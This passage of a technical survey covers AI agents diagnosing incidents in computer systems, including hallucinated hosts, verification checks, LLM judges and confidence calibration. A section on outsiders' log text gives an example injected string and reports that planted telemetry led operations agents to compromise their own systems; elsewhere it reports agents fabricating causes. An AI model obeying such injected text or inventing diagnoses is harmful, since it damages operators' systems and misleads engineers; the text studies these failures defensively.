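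Both errors began with a real result that the agent or its software misread. Tools can prevent many such errors by returning different messages for "no matching records", "permission denied" and "command not found".

### Dependency graphs and the Causely benchmark

The simplest way to show a model the dependency graph is to write it out in the prompt, for example as "web calls checkout, checkout calls orders-db, orders-db runs on db-2." The model can then copy the links instead of making them up. The small Qwen model that Riddell and colleagues tested gave valid propagation paths far more often with the graph in its prompt than when it had to look the graph up.

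A graph of this kind shows where a fault could spread but not where it started. The backup on db-2 and the new version of checkout could both have caused the shop's timeouts. Causely, a company that sells diagnostic software, adds probabilities to the graph. For each possible cause r, the software estimates how likely that cause is to produce each symptom s, and then picks the cause with the highest value of

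P(r) × P(s₁ | r) × P(s₂ | r) × …

Suppose the shop has two symptoms, timeouts in checkout and errors on the website. With invented numbers:

- Pool too small: 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0144
- Disk full: 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.003

The small pool scores almost five times as high as the full disk. The published formula multiplies only over the symptoms that are present, so the lack of a disk alert doesn't count against the full disk. The formula also can't select a cause that is missing from the company's library.

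In May 2026 Causely's own staff published a test of this product. They used a demonstration shop with 24 services and four agent setups: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and two versions of HolmesGPT, an agent built for operations, each using a different model. Each setup answered six questions while a bug in the payment service rejected every transaction, and three while nothing was wrong. They answered every question once with Causely and once without, for a total of 72 runs.

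With Causely, agents answered all 12 root-cause questions correctly, up from 9, and 35 of the 36 questions overall, up from 29. Without Causely, two of the setups each reported an incident in two of their three healthy runs. With it, one setup reported none and the other reported an incident in one run. While the bug was active, agents with Causely took 63% less time and made 78% fewer tool calls.

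These differences all favour the product, but they come from a single fault on a small local system, and Dalal and colleagues report no significance tests. A more basic problem is that the agents could ask Causely directly for the root cause. The benchmark therefore measured how well agents pass on a diagnosis that other software has already made. One fault is not enough to tell how often that diagnosis is wrong, or whether an agent would notice. An independent test with many faults, including some outside the library, would be much more informative. (Even with good evidence, agents sometimes blame a healthy network.)

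### Answers limited to real hosts

A *schema* defines the format of the model's output. It can require a host field and limit it to existing hosts. Before each request, software fetches the current inventory, say web-1, checkout-1, db-1 and db-2, and writes those names into the schema. As the model fills in the field, the software blocks any text that can't form a listed name, so after "db-" the model can write only 1 or 2. A simpler version lets the model answer freely, then rejects any host not on the list.

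If the list is accurate, this keeps db-3 out of that field. The model can still choose db-1, a healthy standby, which may be more dangerous because a lookup would confirm that db-1 exists. The schema should include an "unknown" option, or the model will have to guess when it has too little evidence. A free-text explanation beside the field can still mention a full disk that nobody recorded.

Fixed lists help models use the right terms. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 on classifying the symptoms described in Amazon's reports. The model's score rose from 9.8 to 90.0 out of 100 when the prompt defined the allowed categories. Adding worked examples to a prompt improved results for most fields but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the service category from 90% to 68%.

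Valid formatting is weak evidence that an answer is correct. In the tests by Patel and colleagues, only 0.2% of 10,800 answers failed to parse as valid JSON, a standard data format. The 10,800 included Mistral Small's answers for one dataset, in which it labeled every sample a fault.

### Stale evidence

Graphs, runbooks and inventories describe a system that keeps changing. Chen and colleagues found that a Microsoft dashboard had gained a useful table of errors, but the troubleshooting guide still omitted it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) gives the example of a runbook that goes stale when logging changes. Stale data does the most harm in a schema. If the shop added db-4 this morning and the schema's host list dates from yesterday, the model cannot name the right host even when the logs mention it.

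A live inventory solves this for host names. For written knowledge, Li and colleagues record the code version that each description of the application refers to. When the code changes, their system updates the affected parts and marks playbooks that mention anything removed or renamed. *Incident Memory* (2026) stores each item with its origin, the number of incidents supporting it and the period when it is valid.

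Age alone is a bad reason to discard an entry. The formula that Chen and colleagues used would give almost no weight to a fault that happens once a year. Li and colleagues keep such entries because an agent is least likely to work out a rare fault from scratch. It seems better to tie each entry to the code it describes and discard the entry only when a change to that code makes it wrong.

### Too much telemetry

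More evidence can make a diagnosis worse. Chen and colleagues saw RCACopilot's score fall from 0.689 to 0.440 when they added the original alert and the outputs of its diagnostic steps to the collected diagnostic data. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark of live faults, added noise lowered the rate of correct diagnosis for every combination of agent and model. Riddell and colleagues found that withholding noisy traces improved diagnosis.

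The usual approach is to filter the telemetry before the model sees it, and the short summaries in RCACopilot support this. But a filter can discard the one line that matters, and filtering doesn't guarantee better results overall. In SREGym, the agent Stratus passes only selected telemetry to its model, yet Claude Code, a general coding agent without such a filter, resolved more incidents from start to finish.

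### Log text from outsiders

Anyone who can send a request to a website can write part of its logs. A browser, for example, sends a short text that identifies it, and the server usually records that text unchanged. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that a model reading logs is therefore reading untrusted input. A visitor to the shop could replace the browser's identifying text with "orders-db has moved to db-3", and the agent would find db-3 in a genuine log, so a check that the record exists would pass.

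*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests, specially written requests planted misleading telemetry and led operations agents to compromise their own systems. A filter that accounts for the structure of the telemetry blocked these attacks without harming normal performance. Log templates make such a filter easier to build because they separate the programmer's words from the values, where an outsider's text normally appears.

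## Checking a diagnosis before accepting it

Even with a perfect list of hosts, the shop's agent could still have written "db-3" in its report. A second approach splits the finished diagnosis into separate claims and tests each one against the system, regardless of what evidence the model had. Riddell and colleagues recommend this because many of the claims they examined had weak support or none. They want software to check that each hypothesis has enough evidence, gets the order of events right and agrees with the dependency graph before anyone ranks it.

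*Log-Insight* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing incidents from logs, reports that telling a model to use only the evidence in its prompt is not enough in practice. When the evidence is ambiguous, models still draw on what they learned in training.

### Six checks

Ordinary code can do most of the testing, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. The host exists. Code looks up each host and service in the live inventory.
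2. The cited record exists. Code searches the telemetry for it. The search works best if the agent has to give the record's exact time and source, because a search for paraphrased text can miss a genuine record.
3. The cause came before the symptom.
4. The dependency graph links the cause to the symptom.
5. The signal differs from a healthy period. An error that appears every day explains little about today.
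6. The proposed command parses and survives a dry run, a rehearsal in which the tool lists the changes it would make without making them.

Suppose the shop backs up db-2 every day at 14:01. Three explanations of the timeouts would fare as follows:

| Check | Full disk on db-3 | Backup at 14:01 | New version of checkout at 14:02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host or service exists | Fails | Passes | Passes |
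| Cited record exists | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Cause came first | Nothing to check | Passes | Passes |
| Graph links it to checkout | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Differs from a healthy day | Nothing to check | Fails | Passes |
| Command survives a dry run | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The db-3 explanation fails at the first lookup. The backup explanation passes that lookup and the next three checks, because the backup happened, it started two minutes before the timeouts, and checkout depends on a database on db-2. A command to stop the backup would also pass a dry run, which shows what a command would change but not whether the change would help.

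The comparison with a healthy day casts doubt on the backup, since yesterday's caused no timeouts. It doesn't settle the matter, because today's backup could be larger. A better test is to measure how long each request holds its database connection. With invented numbers, suppose that 150 requests arrive each second and that each normally holds a connection for 50 milliseconds:

- Five connections can serve 5 / 0.05 = 100 requests per second. The queue grows by 50 a second, and after six seconds a new request has to wait three seconds, long enough to time out.
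- Fifty connections can serve 1,000 requests per second. For the backup to overload them, each request would have to hold its connection for more than 50 / 150 = 0.33 seconds, almost seven times the normal figure.

If the metrics still show 50 milliseconds at 14:04, the database has not slowed down and the backup is not the cause. In that case, a trace of one failed request would show the whole delay inside checkout, before any query reaches db-2.

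The simple checks can also give wrong results. A timing check requires knowing when the fault began, but Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, found that engineers' tickets can be several minutes late. Their system for Volvo's driverless mining trucks searches the logs for the last normal moment and the first error instead.

A lookup that finds nothing is ambiguous too, because the system may have lost the record. In *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026), researchers asked agents 60 times whether a healthy service had failed during a nearby incident. The agents wrongly blamed it in 26.7% of cases, sometimes because they mistook lost log records for a silent failure. They made no such errors when the telemetry store could certify that its records for the period were complete.

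### Nine frameworks and two models

Lu and colleagues have the best data on which checks agents skip. They recorded 5,000 investigations, in which ten setups each worked through the same 500 incidents. Nine setups ran different frameworks (the software that runs the agent loop and controls what the model can query) with the same Qwen model, and the tenth ran one of those frameworks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team also reconstructed how the fault spread in each incident, so they could judge an agent's steps as well as its answer.

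| Framework | How it investigates | Named the right service |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkDepth.ai, with Sonnet | Keeps querying as evidence comes in | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | Keeps querying as evidence comes in | 79.6% |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Keeps querying as evidence comes in | 79.2% |
| AIQ | Keeps querying as evidence comes in | 77.6% |
| TaskWeaver | Follows a fixed plan | 65.2% |
| RCLAgent V2 | Gives each step of a trace to a separate agent | 53.4% |
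| GoS | Fixes its hypotheses first, then retrieves evidence at most three times | 48.2% |
| OpenRCA | Stops as soon as it can give an answer | 46.6% |
| OpsAgent | Reads a prepared summary and makes no queries | 45.8% |
| mABC | Does not go back to the evidence | 42.6% |

The five frameworks that researchers designed for root cause analysis ranked last, below the general-purpose agents. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the general-purpose agents' freedom to keep investigating. That is plausible, but the top three frameworks also processed at least 1.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per incident with Qwen, about twice as many as any of the others. Within one framework, doing more work did not help, since failed runs usually took more steps than successful ones.

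Switching ThinkDepth.ai from Qwen to Sonnet added 10.8 percentage points and raised the cost per incident from $0.21 to $4.64. Sonnet also followed up at least part of the relevant evidence from the previous query in 54.3% of its steps, compared with 24.9% for Qwen.

### 154 failed investigations

Two of the researchers then examined every ThinkDepth.ai run that had named the wrong service, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen. They compared the agent's queries with those that would have confirmed the true cause, and sorted the failures by whether the agent had omitted evidence, misread it or reasoned without it. Working separately, they classified 144 of the 154 runs the same way.

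| Share of failed runs | Sonnet | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted: comparison with a healthy period | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Omitted: test of the claimed link between services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Omitted: look at the resources or restarts of a named component | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Omitted: comparison with similar components | 2.0% | 25.0% |
| Omitted: search for the specific part that failed | 18.0% | 16.3% |
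| Omitted: check that the cause came first | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| Misread: silence or missing data taken for health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Misread: loudest signal taken for the cause | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Misread: meaning of a record, such as which side of a call failed | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| No evidence: early suspect kept despite contrary findings | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| No evidence: cause fabricated outside the permitted list | 82.0% | 20.2% |
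| No evidence: source abandoned after an error or blank result | 0% | 12.5% |

The most common omission for both models was claiming that a fault had spread from one service to another without looking at a trace of the calls between them. A dependency graph can't replace the trace, because it shows only that the fault could have spread that way. An automatic timing check would be easy to write, but it would probably have corrected few runs, because few failed to check the order of events.

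An agent can easily mistake a lack of errors for health, because a service that has crashed writes none. A check can catch this by comparing the number of log records with the usual number. It is harder to catch an agent that confuses which side of a call failed. In the shop, for example, checkout logs that it timed out while waiting for a connection to orders-db. An agent that reads this as an error inside orders-db will blame the database, and checking that the records it cites exist won't expose the mistake, because they are all real.

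Sonnet, the stronger model, failed about half as often as Qwen, but about 41 of its failed runs contained a fabricated cause, compared with 21 of Qwen's. The team did not code successful runs for fabricated causes. A cause counted as fabricated if it was not on the list the agent had to choose from, so a schema could have blocked these answers, though it would not have supplied the right one.

### DiagGuard

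Lu and colleagues used this list of failures to build DiagGuard, which uses prompts and tools to add two sets of checks to an existing agent. Neither set has access to the right answer.

Agents usually begin by reading the names of the tables and columns in the telemetry store. Before their first query, the *Grounder* gives them a profile of what the data contain, which draws their attention to kinds of evidence they might otherwise miss. In the shop, the profile might list the size of checkout's connection pool next to the disk metrics for db-2.

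At the start of an investigation, the *Verifier* gives the agent a self-audit covering the evidence that agents tend to skip or misread. When the agent drafts its conclusion, the Verifier makes it reconcile that conclusion with everything it has found.

In one test, a disk fault on a storage machine slowed down the services that depended on it. On its own, the agent blamed an always-noisy advertising service and never checked the storage machines. With DiagGuard, it went on to check them and found the faulty one.

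To measure each part separately, the team ran ThinkDepth.ai on 400 incidents from a different benchmark, five times per version, using a third model called Doubao:

| Version | Correct root cause | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 43.5% | $0.09 |
| With the Verifier | 47.6% | $0.17 |
| With the Grounder | 48.0% | $0.10 |
| With both | 52.5% | $0.16 |

The two gains roughly add up. Extra spending can't explain them, since the Verifier alone cost the most and helped the least.

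DiagGuard improved accuracy in all 14 combinations of framework, model and benchmark, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Both extremes come from a set of only 57 incidents, where 3.5 points is two more correct answers. mABC gained the most, but it started at 3.5% accuracy and was still wrong more than 60% of the time with DiagGuard. Of the frameworks the team tested with DiagGuard, ThinkDepth.ai had done best in the earlier comparison. It gained between 3.5 and 9 points, which is a better guide for a company that already has a good agent.

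On the 57 incidents, the share of runs with an untested link fell from 57.3% to 44.7%, and the share that abandoned a source after an error fell from 15.1% to 4.7%. Misread records did not become less common (11.8% before and 13.6% after, a difference that could be chance). One likely reason is that the same model reads the records and carries out the audit.

### Looking for evidence against a diagnosis

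An agent that checks its own answer may look only for evidence that supports it. In Volvo's system, several agents work separately on each incident, and they must give at least one piece of evidence against each hypothesis or state that they found none. Ordinary code enforces this format. The agents also receive a list of warnings known to be harmless, which partly substitutes for a healthy baseline.

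If the person reporting an incident suggests a cause, only one agent sees the suggestion, and it has to search for evidence for and against it. In one incident, a safety check stopped a truck from dumping its load on a slope. After a remote restart, the truck finished dumping although it was still tilted. The reporter suspected that the spot chosen for the test was the cause. While testing that theory, the agent found the real fault. The restart had created a new safety check that reported a safe angle until its timer ran out. Three agents that had not seen the reporter's theory reached the same conclusion.

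Seegers and colleagues tried the system on 12 past incidents. In 10 of them, its top three hypotheses included the file that engineers later fixed, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools. The system cost $8.69 per incident, while the single agent cost $0.94. Twelve incidents are too few to show that the difference in accuracy is real, and the team did not test the rule about contrary evidence separately.

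### Language models as checkers

Code can confirm that three log lines exist, but it can't easily determine whether they support a claim about the cause. Developers often use an LLM judge for this.

AI judges find planted errors more easily than errors that arise naturally. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to check the benchmark's artificial logs and incident reports. When the researchers inserted errors into material it had already approved, it caught 98% of them. But material that passed one check often failed the next, usually because of a genuine fault, so the researchers required several passes in a row. By about ten passes, many of the remaining complaints were pedantic. A judge run only once per diagnosis will therefore probably miss more than 2% of errors.

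The Volvo study shows how hard it is to check an AI judge against people who disagree with each other. Two engineers from the team that develops the trucks' software rated the hypotheses for the 12 incidents. One found a correct hypothesis in nine cases and the other in only four. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the same nine cases as the first engineer, and GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the stricter engineer on nine of the 12. On a five-point scale, the judges gave the same score as an engineer 25% to 39% of the time, and the two engineers gave the same score 31% of the time. The judges therefore agreed with the engineers about as often as the engineers agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. Claude, the more lenient judge, had also written the hypotheses.

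How well judges and people agree also depends on what they are assessing. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. They largely agreed on the criteria about causes and actions, but less on whether an explanation was brief enough. In *EVIDENT* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer screen, judges and people rarely disagreed about whether an agent had completed its task. They disagreed more often about whether it had seen the necessary evidence and whether that evidence supported its claims, the two questions that matter most when checking a diagnosis.

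Most of these tests gave the judge the answer, which made its job easier. The Volvo judges had the engineers' fix, and the judges that scored summaries in *SLS-Bench* had a model report to compare them with. Even so, the two judges that Iakovlev and colleagues chose correctly graded only 90% and 62% of 50 reports of known quality. The agent that audited failed diagnoses in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* agreed with two reliability engineers about what had gone wrong, but it too was given the correct cause. Nobody has the correct cause during an outage, so judges will probably do worse then. Searching for a fabricated alert is an exception, because the judge needs only the alerts.

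### Shared blind spots

Adding a second judge from another company helps less than one would hope, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models assess the same true and false statements. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false statements that two models accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is then

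p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false diagnoses. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured in the models' answers, both would accept 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8%. For the worst pairs of models, 37% of the statements both accepted were false.

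Choosing models from different families made little difference, and each model's accuracy mattered more. In one set of tests, which read the models' internal activity instead of their answers, using different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require the right answer. A judge assesses two opposite claims separately, such as "the delay came before the query reached db-2" and "the delay came after the query reached db-2". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. The test doesn't catch a judge that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, since those answers are consistent.

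Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Many of the sentences were ones that people also disagreed about, so a panel might do better on plainer questions.

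Kohli used some older models, such as GPT-4o, but the errors of newer ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors than weak ones do. A different kind of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a separate class of models built for grading and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one grading model's confident errors.

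In the shop, two judges that read only the agent's report could easily both accept the backup as the cause, since the account is coherent and every record in it is real. A third judge would add little. Querying how long requests hold their connections would take less compute and be more reliable, because the answer comes from the database rather than another model's reading of the same report.

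## Measuring how sure the model is

Some claims in a diagnosis can't be settled by a query. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, reports that agents often have no easy way to test whether a proposed cause is correct. An engineer deciding whether to act on such a diagnosis would at least want an estimate of how likely it is to be right.

### Five signals

Before writing each token, a model computes a *token probability* for every token that could come next. Suppose that after "db-" the shop's model gives 0.45 to "3" and 0.40 to "2". The near tie suggests that the host name is a guess. Software can average the probabilities over a whole answer, but the average also depends on wording, since "the disk is full" and "storage has run out" mean the same thing but have different probabilities. Some companies don't release these probabilities. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and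 colleagues, 2026) could use them for only one of the three models it compared.

*Stated confidence* is a simpler measure, a percentage that the model gives when prompted. It works with any model, but the percentage is itself generated text and can be as wrong as the diagnosis.

Measuring *agreement among repeated samples* means running the same prompt several times with some randomness and counting how often the most common answer appears. Hammar and colleagues apply a consistency threshold to candidate actions. Counting is harder when the answers are sentences rather than host names, because two sentences can describe the same cause in different words.

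*Semantic entropy* solves this by measuring disagreement in meaning. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The model answers five times. A smaller language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all groups.

Suppose the shop's agent gives five differently worded answers. Three blame the small connection pool, one blames the backup and one blames a full disk:

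−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95

Five answers with the same meaning would score 0, and five that each named a different cause would score 1.61. A score based on wording would be 1.61 in all three cases.

A *separate estimator* is a second program that scores the diagnosis. It can be another language model with its own prompt or a *probe*, which is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples what a model's internal activity looks like when its answer is right.

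| Signal | Access it needs | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider | None |
| Stated confidence | Text only | None, or one if asked afterwards |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Often 5 to 15 |
| Semantic entropy | Text only | Often 5 to 15, plus comparisons by a smaller model |
| Estimator: a prompted model | Text only, often with past incidents | One to dozens |
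| Estimator: a probe | Internal activity and labelled answers | None, or one for a second model |

The call counts are for a single answer, but an agent answers only at the end of an investigation. Repeating the whole investigation ten times takes about ten times as much compute. Repeating only the final step takes much less, but every repeat then uses the same query results. If the agent missed the 14:02 deploy during the investigation, all ten answers will miss it too.

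### Calibration on ten diagnoses

Confidence scores are calibrated if 70% of the diagnoses with a score of 70% are right, and likewise for every other score. Researchers measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error*. They sort diagnoses into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size.

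Here are ten invented diagnoses, five of them right:

| Confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 70% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 0.37 |
| 30% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 0.03 |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.18.

A team can use the same scores to choose which diagnoses to show. *Coverage* is the share of cases for which it shows one. If the team shows all ten diagnoses, coverage is 100% and half of them are wrong. With a cut-off score of 70%, it shows seven, three of which are wrong, so coverage falls to 70% and the error rate to 43%.

 

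A cut-off at 90% lowers coverage to 40% and the error rate to 25%. The team gets fewer wrong answers but loses two of the five right ones.

Suppose that the agent had given every diagnosis a confidence of 50%. Half were right, so its calibration error would be zero, but no cut-off could separate the right diagnoses from the wrong ones. AUROC measures this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right diagnosis scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The scores in the table have an AUROC of 0.70, while the constant 50% has an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

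The same problem is harder to see in log analysis. In *Too Sure to Be Safe*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) tested detectors that learn from labelled logs to classify new ones as normal or anomalous. In one comparison, accuracy was above 99.9% and the calibration error was tiny, but the detector's average confidence on the cases it got wrong rose from 0.90 to nearly 0.99 as it grew. The calibration error is an average over all cases, so one mistake in a thousand barely changes it, even if the detector is very confident in that mistake. Confidence was especially high for missed anomalies.

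Standard rescaling hardly helped: on one dataset, it lowered a GPT-2 detector's confidence in its mistakes from 0.998 to 0.992. The researchers' method learns what the detector's internal activity looks like on correct predictions and lowers the confidence when the activity differs from that pattern. This reduced the figure to 0.566, close to the 0.5 of a random guess between two labels. The detectors are trained classifiers rather than agents, and the method needs internal activity that users of a closed model can't see.

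### PACE-LM

Microsoft researchers built an early estimator for cloud incidents. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, assumed that they could see only the text of a proposed root cause, so their method works whichever model wrote it:

1. Software retrieves similar past incidents with their known causes, about 15 on average.
2. GPT-4 writes several analyses of whether these incidents provide enough evidence to judge the new one, then answers yes or no several times. The share of yes answers is the evidence score.
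3. GPT-4 analyses the proposed cause against the same incidents and rates it for truth, support and useful detail. The average is the cause score.
4. An optimisation step converts the two scores into one confidence level, using cut-offs that gave the lowest calibration error on 2,000 other incidents.

The evidence score matters because GPT-4 overrated wrong causes and underrated right ones when the past incidents were uninformative. On 3,000 test incidents and five sets of proposed causes, the calibration error was 0.053 to 0.084 with both scores and 0.156 to 0.219 with the cause score alone.

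Those numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The models that proposed the causes were right in only 22% to 43% of cases, and an estimator that always gave the average accuracy would also have a very low calibration error. In a more informative check, people judged 86% of GPT-4's causes with a confidence of 80% to 100% to be clearly or very similar to the real cause. GPT-4's overall accuracy was 43.4%, so the high scores did pick out better diagnoses. But GPT-4 supplied most of the correctness labels as well as the confidence scores. The method also depends on an archive, so a new kind of fault would get a low evidence score even if live telemetry made its cause obvious.

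### Confidence in newer agents

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an agent for Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. The researchers tried using the model's stated confidence but dropped it because the number was uncalibrated and changed between runs of the same scenario. They replaced it with a fixed rule, under which the confidence label rises with the share of tool calls that succeed and the number of other sources, such as runbooks and past incidents, that contribute to the prompt.

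Their test covered ten planted faults. Applying the rule to the published counts gives "Very High" to both diagnoses that reviewers graded only partly correct. Three diagnoses with failed tool calls get the lower label "High", though reviewers graded all three fully correct. Ten cases can't establish a trend, but the mismatch is easy to explain. The label measures whether the agent collected data, and an agent can successfully collect data from the wrong place. One of the six engineers the team interviewed warned that showing a high label too early could mislead responders.

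When an investigation has many steps, calibrated confidence scores for each step aren't enough to show how often every step will be right. For example, an agent might take ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, and state 90% confidence each time. If the errors are independent, all ten steps will be right in about 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰), but if the errors all fall in the same runs, the figure is 90%.

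*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence during real runs of up to 50 steps with four models. Stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps, when an operations agent would propose a repair.

An agent's confidence may also depend on the kind of tool it uses. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence made agents overconfident because the results were noisy, while tools that gave definite feedback kept their reasoning grounded. A log search is probably closer to the first kind and a dry run to the second.

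### Whether models use their confidence

A confidence signal inside the model is of little use if it doesn't affect behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect with four-choice factual questions. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 of them and got 63.7% right. The researchers then added an option to abstain, which GPT-4o chose on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those on which its token probabilities had shown low confidence. It behaved roughly as if it abstained whenever its confidence was below 77%. Abstaining on more than half the questions raised its accuracy on the rest only to 69.1%.

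To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of a different model, Gemma 3 27B. They computed the average difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new ones. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, so confidence drives abstention, at least in this model. However, confidence is a poor indicator of whether an answer is correct, because a probe on the same activity separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

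Explicit thresholds affected GPT-4o's behavior, but it did not follow them literally. When the prompt set the threshold at 46%, the model still abstained about half the time at 80% confidence. An operator who writes "act only if you are 80% sure" may therefore get a different cutoff.

Zong and colleagues instead told the model the payoffs, turning Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading into an instruction. In their I-CALM prompt, they ask for a confidence score, list five principles such as making no assumptions without evidence, and state that a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" +0.4. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds the 0.4 for "I don't know" only when p is above 0.7.

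They compared I-CALM with a plain prompt on questions about obscure facts. They also ranked answers by stated confidence and kept the same number as I-CALM did:

| Model | Plain prompt: coverage, error rate | I-CALM: coverage, error rate | Ranking by confidence: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53.3% | 56.4%, 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9%, 44.4% | 70.6%, 32.2% | 33.0% |
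| Llama 3 8B | 96.3%, 68.3% | 44.7%, 51.5% | 57.1% |

I-CALM clearly beat the plain prompt, but simple ranking did better for GPT-5 mini and almost as well for Gemini. The models weren't calculating expected payoffs. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, yet 42.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 41.8% under the ordinary penalty. The reward for abstaining had much more effect than the penalty.

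Both studies use short factual questions that models answer from memory. An agent investigating an incident can look for more evidence, and its answer may contain several claims, so neither study shows how well these methods would work on a diagnosis.

### The same wrong cause every time

Repeated sampling assumes that a model's mistakes vary. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked at questions on which they don't. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer and that answer was wrong. They then measured how well each signal separated errors from right answers, using four models and two sets of questions:

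| Signal | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's assessment of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's activity | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy went from excellent to useless. It often fell below 0.5 because a repeated error has almost no entropy, while some right answers vary a little and so look less certain. Token probabilities did little better. A model's assessment of its own answer kept some value, and the probes kept most of theirs. (The probes in the table learned from one set of questions and faced the other.)

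As models grew, errors that varied became much rarer, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, makes the remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen models. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to a problem matched rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 61% to 74% for the larger model on hard science questions. Reasoning also produced fewer wrong answers, so majority voting did not become less useful overall. But in the smaller model, a high probability for the final answer was a sign that the answer was right only when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, it was a sign that the answer was wrong, so a team can't safely tune a cut-off in one mode and reuse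 it in the other.

A second model was the most useful addition in the study by Tan and colleagues, and it needs only the text of the answer. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. This seems to conflict with the shared errors that Gorbett and Kohli found among judges, but the question format probably explains part of the difference. Two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer to a true-or-false question, which has only one, than to a trivia question, which has many. An incident falls somewhere between, since the telemetry usually supports only a few plausible causes. In the shop, two models that see a backup at 14:01 and no deploy could both name the backup as the cause in every sample.

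Repeated sampling will sometimes catch an invented name, because the model may make up a different one each time. But Churilov found that even different models can invent the same package names, and fifteen runs of one model could easily produce the invented name "db-3" fifteen times.

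## Deciding when to abstain instead of acting

Whether the shop's agent should act depends on how much harm a mistake could do, as well as on how confident the agent is. Even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated, an agent that is 80% sure will be wrong one time in five. That error rate is acceptable for a restart that takes seconds but far too high for a failover that could lose customers' orders.

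### The cost rule

Suppose the agent can either act or escalate, which means passing the incident to the engineer on call. Let B be what a right action gains compared with escalating, H what a wrong action loses compared with escalating, and p the chance that the action is right. On average, acting gains

p × B − (1 − p) × H.

Escalating gains zero by definition, so the agent should act when this sum is positive. That happens when

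p > H / (B + H).

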